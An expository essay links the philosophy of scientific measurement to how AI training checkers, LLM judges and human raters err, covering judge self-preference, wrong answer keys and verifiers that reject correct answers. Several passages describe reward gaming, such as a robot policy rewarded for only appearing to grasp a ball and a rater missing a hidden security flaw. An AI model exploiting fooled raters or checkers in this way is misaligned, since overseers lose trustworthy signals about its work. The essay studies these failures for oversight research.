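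Perrin's methods could have given different values for Avogadro's number because nobody had fixed its value in advance. To test a moral standard in the same way, developers would need sources of moral judgement that don't derive from the standard or share the mistakes of the people who wrote it.

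## Theory-laden observation and how blinding limits it

Instruments that work on different principles can still give the same wrong result if the people reading them all expect it. Philosophers call an observation theory-laden when its content or use depends on theoretical assumptions. The term covers three separate claims, about what people perceive, what their reports mean and what a reading can be evidence for.

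### Perception, meaning and evidence

Norwood Hanson, an American philosopher, introduced the term "theory-laden" in 1958. He asked whether Kepler, who thought the Earth goes round the Sun, and Tycho Brahe, who thought the Sun goes round the Earth, see the same thing at dawn. Hanson argued that in one sense they don't. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, supported a similar claim with an experiment in which psychologists gave people brief glimpses of playing cards, some of them in the wrong colour. People shown a black four of hearts reported an ordinary red one. They described the card correctly only after repeated exposures.

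Norton (2025), in *The Terminal Obsession*, replies that Hanson confuses two senses of "see". Kepler and Tycho receive the same visual stimulation and interpret it differently, just as two people can look at a house that only one of them recognises as a childhood home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (January 2026 revision) accepts that theory affects perception but argues that scientists can often correct the effect. From 1875 Arthur Worthington drew the splashes of falling drops as symmetrical. When he photographed them in 1894, they were irregular. He then found that some of his old drawings had also shown irregular splashes, which he had dismissed as accidents.

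Paul Feyerabend held that observation reports get their meaning from theories, so "mass" means one thing to a follower of Newton and another to a follower of Einstein. Supporters of rival theories would then have no observation reports in common, and no experiment could decide between the theories. Norton answers that scientists can "wind back" to an earlier stage of the measurement and describe it in terms that neither theory disputes.

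One of his examples is Hippolyte Fizeau's 1851 measurement of light in flowing water. Light travels through still water at c/n, where c is its speed in empty space and n is the water's refractive index. If the water flows at speed v in the same direction, the light gains only v(1 − 1/n²), or about 44% of the water's speed. Fizeau thought the water partly dragged the ether with it, the ether being a medium that physicists then believed carried light. Einstein's theory gives the same figure without an ether. Supporters of either theory could accept the measurement because Fizeau needed only the refractive index, the water's flow rate and the shift in a pattern of light and dark bands.

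The third claim, from the physicist Pierre Duhem, is that a reading is not evidence of anything without some theory. A visitor to a laboratory sees a spot of light moving along a ruler, while the physicist says she is measuring electrical resistance. When Hermann von Helmholtz timed impulses in a nerve, the intervals were too short to perceive, so he had a current deflect a needle during each one. He needed to assume that the deflection was proportional to the time to learn anything about nerves from the needle's position.

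Norton's reply to Feyerabend doesn't refute Duhem, because a description that is neutral between two theories still depends on other theories. Duhem's claim is the hardest of the three to deny, and it also applies to rewards. A reward of 1 is evidence of a correct answer only if the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

### When the assumptions do no harm

One reply to Duhem, made in the Encyclopedia, is that the assumptions do no harm if they are true, and that they are what make the reading informative. This is right, but it helps only people who have some reason to think their assumptions are true. Kosso's reply, that a test isn't circular if its assumptions are independent of the theory being tested, shows where such reasons can come from. For example, someone who doubted Helmholtz's needle could have tested it with currents of known duration, without using a nerve.

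A test can be fair even without this independence, but not if its assumptions guarantee the result. Robert Millikan assumed that all electrons have the same charge before he measured the charges on oil drops. His measurements could still have contradicted this assumption, because the charges might not have been multiples of any single number.

LIGO detects gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space from events such as black hole collisions. It is a harder case because physicists use models based on Einstein's general relativity to extract the signals, then use the signals to test general relativity under conditions where it has had few other tests. They reduce the circularity with two checks, either of which could count against the theory. They subtract the modelled signal to see whether only noise remains, and they check whether the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of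 a signal imply the same properties for the colliding objects.

### Observers who report what they expect

Some differences between observers have little to do with theory. Astronomers used to time when a star reached its highest point by watching it cross lines in a telescope. Nevil Maskelyne, Britain's Astronomer Royal, dismissed his assistant David Kinnebrook, whose times were 0.5 to 0.8 seconds later than his own. In 1823 the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel concluded that careful observers can differ by a constant amount without meaning to. Differences of up to a second were common enough to worry navigators, since an error of one second corresponds to 0.29 miles at the equator.

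Astronomers called the difference between two observers' timings their personal equation. It showed that at least one of them was wrong, but not which one. In 1887 William Christie, a later Astronomer Royal, described a machine with artificial stars whose true crossing times astronomers could determine. Each observer could use it to measure his own error and subtract it.

Errors due to expectation are harder to subtract, because they depend on what the observer believes about each case. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he and his colleagues detected as a slight brightening of a faint light. The American physicist Robert Wood visited in 1904 and secretly removed a prism that was supposed to spread the rays out. The observers, who were working in the dark, kept reporting the same results.

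James Chadwick, a colleague of Ernest Rutherford, carried out a more systematic test in the 1920s. Hans Pettersson's assistants watched a screen for faint flashes made by particles striking it, and reported flashes from silicon and several other elements. Rutherford's assistants saw none. Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and had the assistants there watch the screen while he alternated, without telling them, between normal operation and a setting in which no particle could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. Pettersson's assistants therefore had a J close to zero as instruments, and both laboratories agreed to reject their data.

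### Blind analysis and planted signals

Expectations can also influence what researchers do after taking a reading. In April 1912 Millikan wrote "Publish" beside his data for one oil drop. He then calculated the charge, found that it disagreed with his other results, and wrote "Won't work". He never published the result or explained why he left it out. Something may have been wrong with that drop. But a researcher who looks for faults only in surprising results will keep faulty results that match expectations, and the published results will agree more closely than the measurements justify.

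Blind analysis prevents this by hiding the result until the researchers have made their decisions. In one version, a colleague picks a secret number and adds it to the result. Suppose theory predicts 10, the data give 9.6 and the secret number is 3.7. The analysts see 13.3. They can still correct for known errors and decide which data to exclude. They can also check whether different parts of the data agree, since the colleague adds the same number to the result from each part. But they can't tell whether a correction moves the result toward 10 or away from it. When they have finished, they commit to publishing the result, and then the colleague reveals the secret number. The method doesn't remove faults in the apparatus, since an instrument that reads too high still does so in a blind analysis.

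LIGO's physicists tested their whole procedure differently, by letting a small team add false signals to the data without telling anyone else whether or when it had done so. In September 2010 the detectors recorded what looked like two dense objects spiralling together. The physicists spent months checking the equipment and estimating how often noise alone would look like this. To make the estimate, they shifted one detector's record by several seconds relative to the other's. A gravitational wave takes about a hundredth of a second to travel between the sites, so any match after the shift had to be a coincidence. They concluded that noise would produce an event this strong about once in 7,000 years, and they drafted a paper. In March 2011 they opened a sealed envelope and learned that the team had added the signal.

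The exercise showed that the physicists could recognise a signal and were prepared to announce one. It was a poor test of how often they would announce a signal that wasn't there, which Chadwick's blank runs had tested in Pettersson's laboratory. The planted signal was also calculated from general relativity, the theory behind the search, so finding it was no evidence that they would notice a signal the theory didn't predict.

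### Judges that favour their own answers

Developers who use a language model as a judge often hide which model wrote each answer and shuffle the order of the answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested how much bias remains. They had eight models answer 620 medical questions that American physicians had asked in practice. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one.

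Ansari and colleagues measured a judge's bias by comparing the rank it gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer. If the others put it fourth on average and its own judge put it second, the bias is two places. Counting how often a judge puts its own answer first is a poor measure of bias, because its answer may be the best. The table gives the study's results for five judges.

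| Judge | Places by which it favoured its own answers | Extra points it gave them, on a scale of 0 to 5 | Rival answers it ranked below its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above those of nearly every rival, but the other judges also ranked them highly. The two Qwen models mostly ranked their own answers low, though not as low as the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges gave them but still ranked them more than two places higher than the others did, so a developer who checked only the scores would have concluded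 that it underrated its own answers.

Adjusting for the order of the answers left the average unchanged. On 200 of the questions, revealing the models' names slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so hiding them had done almost nothing to prevent it. Something in the answers must have appealed to the models that wrote them. Earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues suggests that it is familiarity, since judges favoured text they found predictable more strongly than people did. Alternatively, a model may write the kind of answer it considers good and then judge by the same standard. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their comparison with physicians' judgements, so it isn't clear whether the judges overrated their own answers or the other judges underrated them.

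In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a cue by having ten models select from ready-made sentences. Each model chose the 20 most useful elements for a story from a list of 200, and did this thirty times. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher ratings on average, but nearly every judge rated the best selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges whose ratings hardly varied, Chae and colleagues found that judges preferred their own selections by only 0.003 points.

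This supports the familiar-style explanation. It also counts somewhat against the shared-standards explanation, since each model had chosen the most useful sentences by its own standards. But the judges rated qualities such as originality and coherence, which may differ from the criteria the models used to choose the sentences.

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled each selection either "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher, regardless of who had made them. This seems to conflict with Ansari and colleagues' finding that revealing names slightly reduced bias. The results may differ because Ansari and colleagues showed product names, which a judge had to recognise as its own, next to eight full answers, while Chae and colleagues told the judge directly and gave it much less material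 to judge. Hiding authorship is still worthwhile, but it removes only the bias that comes from knowing the author.

Using a judge that wrote none of the answers removes exact self-preference, but not every related bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured models from their own family, and even models that merely behave similarly. Judges from different developers also share many errors.

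### Judging what one cannot solve

Some apparent self-preference arises simply because the judge can't solve the problem. It will then often accept its own wrong answer as correct, but it will often accept another model's too. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts as self-preference only how much more often a judge favours its own wrong answer than it favours a similarly wrong answer from a comparable model. If a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one in 40% of cases, and the comparable model's wrong answer in 36%, only four percentage points count as self-preference. According to Chae and colleagues, the study attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to this kind of uncertainty in judges.

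Hiding the author doesn't make a judge better at the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which general-purpose language models lost about 20 points of judging accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost 8. A reference answer helps but introduces other errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without a reference tend to accept too many wrong answers, while judges with one give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits.

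People who do a kind of work are better placed to judge it. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the group applies the standards it expects of human work. In a second report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met those standards.

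### Planting known answers

Developers can test a judge by giving it answers whose quality they already know, as Christie did with his artificial stars. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, gives its judges three such essays for every case: the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an essay that only repeats the facts. The reference solution can reveal a judge that rejects good work, and the other two, like Chadwick's blank runs, can reveal one that accepts bad work.

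Planted answers can reveal biases that remain when names are hidden and the order is shuffled. Ansari and colleagues describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers still scored highly when paired with unrelated questions, even though an answer to the wrong question deserves no credit for its length. In Ansari and colleagues' own study, doubling an answer's length was associated with an improvement of 1.31 places, but some of this may have been deserved, since longer answers can be more complete.

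A judge that rejects an essay on the wrong case might still miss a subtle legal mistake. LIGO's planted signal was a demanding test because it resembled a real signal. An equally demanding test for a judge would use mistakes like those the policy makes, and someone would have to know that they are mistakes. This is feasible for exam questions but much harder for problems nobody has solved.

Human graders benefit from blinding too. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), people graded mathematical proofs without seeing which model had written them. They could also mark a verdict as uncertain, or abstain if a proof was beyond their expertise. Graders forced to give a verdict might have judged a proof by how convincing it sounded.

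### Answer keys that contain the model's own mistakes

Blinding withholds information that would bias a grader, so it can't help if the bias is already in the answer key. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied keys made from a model's own wrong answers. They started with the data behind the puzzling result that rewarding incorrect answers improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 24.1 points. After rechecking it, they found that 16.4% was unsuitable, mostly because answers marked as incorrect were correct. They removed the unsuitable data and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong labels.

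The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on newer and harder competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, which suggests that much of the original gain came from learning the format. When allowed several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than it had before training. Yet its average reward during training was about two and a half times that of the model trained on correct labels. Its labels were mistakes it already tended to make, so it had little to learn in order to match them.

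Averaged over the tests, the damage grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. With half the labels wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five modified algorithms, including the forward correction with the true error rates supplied. None beat the ordinary algorithm by more than two points on all the tests.

An example shows why the correction fails. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. On half the questions, the answer key lists that wrong answer instead of the correct one. The checker then rejects half of all correct answers, so b is 0.5. It accepts about 29% of wrong answers, so J is about 0.21, and the theory of random errors predicts slow improvement. But with b at 0.5, the forward correction weights accepted answers by 0.5 and rejected ones by −0.5. On every question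 with a bad key, it therefore still makes the listed wrong answer more likely and the correct answer less likely.

Only rechecking the labels solved the problem. Zhu and Kang also corrected 600 examples from BIRD, a set of tasks in which models turn questions into database queries. People had written the original labels, and 372 of them were wrong. Across five models, accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% higher after training on the corrected examples than after training on the originals.

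### Modelling what a rater believes

Human raters can also be wrong about what a system did. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. The policy was rewarded for appearing to grasp the ball, and hiding the policy's identity from the raters wouldn't have changed that.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose working out what the rater believed. If developers know that the rater thought the hand was holding the ball, they can treat the approval as evidence that the rater values grasping. In their theory, each behaviour has features. For each feature, λ is its actual strength, ε is the strength the rater believes it has, and R is how much the rater values it. Then

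rating = sum of ε × R over all features

intended reward = sum of λ × R over all features

Developers use the ratings and the rater's beliefs to calculate R, and then combine R with the actual features.

Suppose a rater gives a working program 2 points without noticing that it has a security flaw. The rater believes the program's only relevant feature is that it works, so working must be worth 2. A second program also works but has an obvious security flaw, and the rater gives it −3. The flaw must then be worth −5. The intended reward for the first program is therefore 2 − 5 = −3, and training on the raw rating of 2 would have rewarded the hidden flaw.

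Without the second program, the rater would never have knowingly judged a flaw, so the ratings would be compatible with any value for flaws, even a positive one. Lang and Forré prove that the ratings are sufficient if the features of every possible behaviour are weighted sums of the features the rater believed were present in the rated examples. Raters can misjudge some examples as long as developers know how the raters misjudged them.

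This is a theory of the instrument for human ratings. It describes how a rater turns a behaviour into a number, so developers can use it to correct ratings of cases the rater misunderstood. But developers need to know a lot to use it. To correct the first program's rating, they must know both that the program has a flaw and that the rater missed it. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to represent the features and the rater's beliefs, but they haven't tested this, and those models would also be instruments with their own errors.

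The theory also gives wrong answers if it is wrong about the rater. If developers know that working is worth 2 but assume the rater noticed the flaw in the first program, they will conclude that flaws are worth 0. From that one rating, they can't tell whether the rater missed the flaw or didn't mind it.

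## Deciding whether the theory or the instrument is at fault

When a rating doesn't penalize a security flaw, the developer may not be able to tell whether the rater missed the flaw or didn't mind it. Scientists face a similar problem whenever a prediction fails. The theory may be false, the instrument may be faulty, or the mistake may lie in something nobody thought to question.

### What a failed prediction refutes

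No theory predicts an observation by itself. To predict where a planet will appear in a telescope, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, but also the masses of the other planets, a correction for the bending of light in the atmosphere and an accurate clock. Philosophers call these extra claims auxiliary assumptions. If T is the theory, A₁ to Aₙ are the auxiliary assumptions and O is the predicted observation, the argument has this form:

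1. If T and A₁ and … and Aₙ are all true, then O will occur.
2. O does not occur.
3. Therefore at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

Logic alone can't take us past step 3. Duhem made this point in 1906 about physics and the sciences that rely on its instruments. He thought physicists would eventually decide when to give up a theory by using their good sense, which no rule of logic can replace. He therefore didn't conclude that they may blame whatever they like.

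In 1951, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the broader claim that we test all our beliefs against experience together, including those of mathematics and even logic, and that we can keep any one of them if we change enough of the others. The name "Duhem–Quine thesis" covers both claims, but only Duhem's follows from the argument above. Quine's also requires that a suitable set of changes always exists. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected that nobody had shown this, except in trivial ways such as changing what words mean.

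### Uranus and Mercury

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory of gravity. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France kept Newton's theory and questioned the assumption that no large planet lay beyond Uranus. Each calculated where such a planet would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope in Berlin at the place Le Verrier had given him and found Neptune within one degree of it.

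In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly with each orbit, and it shifts faster than Newton's theory predicts. Later astronomers put the excess at 43 arcseconds a century, about a hundredth of a degree. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, perhaps a planet closer to the Sun, called Vulcan. Several observers reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity predicts the extra 43 arcseconds without any new matter, so this time the theory was at fault.

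Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet to explain the motions of both Uranus and Mercury, and before anyone searched, neither proposal was obviously better. Both were reasonable because astronomers could look for the planet without assuming anything about why Uranus or Mercury had strayed from its predicted orbit. The failure to find Vulcan still did not refute Newton's theory, since a ring of dust might have had the same effect on Mercury. Astronomers gave up the theory only when they had a better one.

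### Dividing the blame by probability

Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, think they can say more than Duhem did. They ask how probable each combination of theory and assumptions was beforehand, and how well it predicts what happened.

Jon Dorling first made such a calculation in 1979, for a puzzle about the moon, and repeated it in a simpler form in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). Astronomers knew that the moon seemed to be gradually speeding up. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted this, and astronomers celebrated the result. Decades later Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected calculation explained only about half of the effect. The same observations now counted against Newton's theory, yet astronomers lost hardly any confidence in it. They gave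 up an auxiliary assumption that most of them had found plausible, that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation are too small to matter. They used the rotating Earth as their clock, so a slowing Earth would make the moon appear to speed up.

Dorling supposed that a typical astronomer gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and a steady Earth a probability of 0.6. If the Earth is not steady, the discrepancy is unsurprising under any theory of gravity, so he assigned it a relative likelihood of 1. If the Earth is steady and Newton is wrong, a rival theory must explain the discrepancy. Most of the serious rivals couldn't, so he set that likelihood at 1/50.

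| Newton's theory | Steady Earth | Probability before | Relative likelihood of the observation | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 1 | 0.897 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 1/50 | 0.003 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 1 | 0.100 |

The probability of Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to 0.897, while the probability that the Earth rotates at a steady rate falls from 0.6 to 0.003. If these numbers resemble what the astronomers believed, they were being reasonable, not stubborn, when they kept Newton's theory. They were also right, since the tides do slow the Earth's rotation.

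Dorling shows that the assumption takes the blame mainly because the rival theories predict the result so badly, not because the assumption was less probable to begin with. Even if the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the assumption falls to 0.067. He contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall. Many rival theories predicted that they would rise, so when they rose, blaming an auxiliary assumption could not save Marx's theory.

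The philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a different Bayesian formula in 2001. He considered cases where the observation matters only because it shows that the theory T and the assumption H can't both be true. The new probability of the theory is then

p(T) × (1 − p(H)) / (1 − p(T) × p(H))

With Dorling's starting figures, the theory's probability falls to 0.78 and the assumption's to 0.13. The table would give the same results if its last three rows all had a likelihood of 1. The theory's probability falls further with this formula because the formula ignores how poorly rival theories predict the result.

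Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, denies that such calculations solve Duhem's problem. She compares Dorling's calculation to a homework exercise in which the student already knows how the scientists reacted and has to find probabilities that make the reaction rational. Dorling admits that his figures are guesses, but says the result holds over a wide range of starting probabilities. That is true only while the 1/50 stays small. Suppose two astronomers both start with the theory at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, but one of them assigns half of his belief in rival theories to ones that could explain the moon's motion. For him the theory falls to 0.21 and the assumption only to 0.64, so he blames Newton's theory. Both astronomers have reasoned correctly, and they can't use the formula to settle which of them is right about the rivals.

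Mayo herself thinks scientists find out where an error lies by testing for particular errors. Her approach can work together with the Bayesian one, since the result of testing the clock is also evidence that a Bayesian can put into the formula. But a test helps only if people who disagree about the theory can agree that it was done properly.

### Weber's waves and the experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins, who began studying gravitational-wave researchers in 1972, doubts that scientists can always tell whether the theory or the instrument is at fault. Collins (2018) explains in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that a difficult experiment depends on skills that nobody can fully write down, so the only reliable way to tell whether it was done well is to see whether it gives the right result. That check isn't available when people disagree about what the right result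 is. Collins calls this problem the experimenters' regress.

His main example is Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland, who reported in 1969 that two widely separated detectors, both large metal cylinders, had responded at the same moments. He attributed this to gravitational waves. Physics Today's *No gravity-wave confirmation by the new experiments* (1973) describes two attempts to repeat the finding. Richard Garwin and James Levine at IBM saw nothing in 18 days, and Anthony Tyson at Bell Labs saw nothing in three months.

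Garwin and Weber argued about the instruments in letters published in Physics Today in December 1974 as *Detection of gravity waves challenged*. Garwin reported that a mistake in Weber's computer program had created nearly all the coincidences in one four-day stretch of data. Weber's group had also found an excess of coincidences with a detector in Rochester before learning that one clock was set to Eastern Daylight Time and the other to Greenwich Mean Time, which put the two sets of signals four hours apart. Levine showed that choosing thresholds selectively could produce an excess even from random data. He split two streams of random numbers into 40 segments and chose for each segment whichever of nine pairs of thresholds gave the most coincidences. The total was six standard deviations above chance.

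Weber replied that Garwin's cylinder had a tenth the mass of Weber's smallest working detectors and was among the least sensitive in use. He said that two of the laboratories that checked his tape had made larger mistakes than his, and that the coincidences remained after his group corrected the program. Each man could therefore attribute the other's result to instrument error.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* that physicists had good reasons to side with Weber's critics. The critics fed acoustic pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them. Weber couldn't detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis. They also tried his method on their data, in case their own method was hiding the waves, and still found none. The six groups that had seen no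 waves also exchanged data and programs and confirmed one another's results.

This does break the circle, because the pulses were real whether or not gravitational waves exist. Collins objects that an acoustic pulse is only a stand-in for a gravitational wave, and a detector might respond to one and miss the other. Franklin accepts in his *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the gravity-wave experiments are not typical, and says that in most experiments there is little doubt that the stand-in resembles the real signal. So the regress is a real danger when nobody has yet detected the thing in question, but it isn't a general reason to distrust experiments.

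Collins and Franklin also disagree less than they first appear to. Franklin agrees that no formal rule decided the matter. Collins once thought he was showing that gravitational waves were a social construct, but by 1981 he had concluded he could show only that data don't force agreement in the short term while some scientists are willing to keep arguing. When LIGO detected a wave in 2015, he was convinced within days. From then on, he writes, physicists could judge a detector by whether it finds the waves they expect.

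### Sixty nanoseconds

Physicists found the fault more directly in a later case. OPERA, a detector beneath the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva. Neutrinos are very light particles that pass easily through rock. In September 2011, OPERA's physicists announced that the neutrinos had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Light takes 2.4 milliseconds to make the trip, so the neutrinos seemed to be faster than light by about one part in 40,000, which relativity forbids.

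Most physicists suspected the instrument. Relativity had passed many tests, and in 1987 astronomers had detected neutrinos from an exploding star within hours of its light. If those neutrinos had been as fast as OPERA's seemed to be, they would have arrived about four years early, although they had much less energy and might have behaved differently. None of this showed what was wrong with OPERA. According to Live Science's *Loose Cable Explains Faulty 'Faster-than-light' Neutrino Result*, a repeat run in November gave the same early arrival. The repeat used the same clocks and cables, so it couldn't reveal a fault in them.

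The search led to the timing system, where CERN named two suspected faults in February 2012, according to Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012). One was in the oscillator that time-stamped events, and the other was in the connector of an optical fibre. According to *Hitches emerge as culprit in 'faster-than-light' particle (Update)* (2012), the fibre carried the time signal eight kilometres from a GPS receiver above ground to the detector. A bad connection delayed the signal, so the underground clock ran late and recorded each neutrino as arriving too early. The oscillator's error had the opposite effect and partly offset this.

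OPERA's physicists confirmed this using LVD, a neighbouring detector. Both detectors record muons, particles that cosmic rays produce, and a few muons pass through both. The two recorded times for these muons should differ by the same amount every year, but OPERA's had shifted during the years in question. Strassler (2012) concludes in *Denouement* that a badly screwed-in fibre caused most of the anomaly and that clock drift played a smaller part. This evidence didn't depend on whether neutrinos can travel faster than light, because the muon times would reveal a late clock either way.

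### When a rejection counts against the checker

In training, the same question arises each time a checker rejects an answer. The policy may have made a mistake, or the checker may have. Suppose a checker rejects 12% of correct answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones. With s for the policy's success rate, a for the false-positive rate and b for the false-negative rate, the probability that a rejected answer is correct is

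sb / (sb + (1 − s)(1 − a))

If the policy is right 30% of the time, 1,000 answers include 300 correct ones, of which the checker rejects 36, and 700 wrong ones, of which it rejects 693. The probability that a rejected answer is correct is then 36/729, or 0.05, so it makes sense to blame the policy. If the policy is right 90% of the time, the checker rejects 108 correct answers and 99 wrong ones, and the probability rises to 0.52. If the policy is right 98% of the time, it is 0.86. The checker's error rates are the same in each case, but when the policy is accurate enough, a rejection is evidence against the checker, just as a conflict with a well-tested theory is evidence against a new instrument.

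This reasoning can fail in two ways. First, engineers need to know how often the policy is right, and they can't learn that from the checker's verdicts unless they already know the checker's error rates. This is a small version of the experimenters' regress, and they can escape it the same way, by using cases whose answers they know independently. Second, b may not stay at 12%. A policy that has learned to write fractions in the format a checker accepts will seldom have correct answers rejected for that reason. If b falls to 1% by the time the policy is right 90% of the time, a rejected answer is correct with a probability of only 0.08. Wrongful rejections caused by an incorrect answer key won't decline this way, because the policy can't match a wrong key by changing its format.

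### What auditors find among rejected answers

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited rejections by Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker. A 7-billion-parameter model answered each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and Prime Verifier rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two other language models then compared these with the answer key, and Xu and colleagues counted a rejection as wrongful only if both models judged the answer correct. By this measure, 87,000 rejections, or 38.5%, were wrongful. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these answers by hand and found that all but one were correct. The most common causes of wrongful rejection were words in an answer or in the key, differences in formatting, and different notations for the same thing, such as an interval and an inequality.

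This figure is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. The model gave roughly a million answers. If nearly all were in the required format and the accepted ones were correct, the checker rejected only about 10% of correct answers. An ordinary false-negative rate can therefore produce a large number of wrongful rejections when the model is usually right.

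The evidence from physics is more extreme. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 308 apparent errors on six sets of physics problems. They attributed 194 to the problems or their reference solutions, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. In one case, the grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. In another, the problem did not specify which of two conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

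These proportions don't apply to all rejections. For four of the six sets, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, had failed on every attempt. Such questions are the most likely to have a faulty answer key, but repeated failure doesn't prove that they do. On one sound question about a projectile that explodes in flight, the model misapplied the same principle in all four attempts, treating the fragments as if they had all landed at once.

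*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested several models on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a specialist about a day or less. The problems had numerical answers that a model could hardly guess. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, at first seemed to have failed several of them. The researchers consulted the leading experts who had supplied those problems, and the experts found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Astra's answers matched all the corrected solutions, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

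The experts knew which answers they were rechecking and what the model had said, so the analysis wasn't blind. They also had more reason to recheck a solution that conflicted with a strong model than one that agreed with it. Neither point casts much doubt on the corrections, since an expert can follow a calculation and see where it went wrong. A solution and a model's answer are also unlikely to agree on a precise number if either rests on a mistake, unless both rest on the same one.

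A disagreement with a weaker model would have been less informative. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 50 problems. With the error rates in the earlier example, a rejected answer from a model that is right 54% of the time has only a 12% chance of being correct. Investigating all of its failures would uncover the same faulty solutions, but among many more real mistakes.

### Updates that always blame the policy

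People corrected the answer key because they looked into why Astra's answers disagreed with it. In ordinary training, nobody looks into such disagreements, and the algorithm has no term for the possibility that the checker is wrong. In Dorling's terms, the algorithm assigns a probability of 1 to the auxiliary assumption that the checker is right, so any disagreement counts entirely against the theory.

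Group Relative Policy Optimization even penalizes a rejected answer most when the policy usually succeeds, although the rejection is then much more likely to be the checker's mistake. When the checker accepts two answers out of eight, as in the earlier example, each rejected answer has an advantage of about −0.58. When it accepts seven, the one rejected answer has an advantage of about −2.65, so the algorithm pushes against it more than four times as hard.

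When the checker wrongly rejects a whole group of answers, the policy learns nothing from that group. Early in one of their training runs, Xu and colleagues found that Prime Verifier accepted no answers for about half of the problems, compared with 35% when language models judged the answers. The policy could sometimes solve the problems that made up the difference, and might have learned from them. They also report that the share of problems with at least one wrongful rejection rose throughout training, to about 47% for one model and 51% for another. This share is cumulative and can't fall, so its rise isn't evidence that the checker was getting worse.

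Doubt about the checker has to come from somewhere else. An engineer may read some rejected answers, as the physicists did, or developers can build a second check into training. Xu and colleagues added a small language model that looks for correct answers among those the rule rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised the trained policy's average score from 51.8 to 54.5. The added model can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it cannot correct cases where the rule accepted a wrong answer.

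Developers could also let a policy object that a question is faulty. But a checker that compares answers with a key would mark the objection wrong, so training would discourage even justified objections. Developers also couldn't trust every objection. Without web access, Astra labeled two of the physics problems impossible, but both had solutions.

### Values and errors behind the same behaviour

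The problem becomes harder when developers try to infer people's values from their behaviour. People's choices reflect both their values and their mistakes, so when a choice seems to conflict with someone's values, the person may have chosen badly or the developers may have misunderstood those values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that developers can't tell which from behaviour alone.

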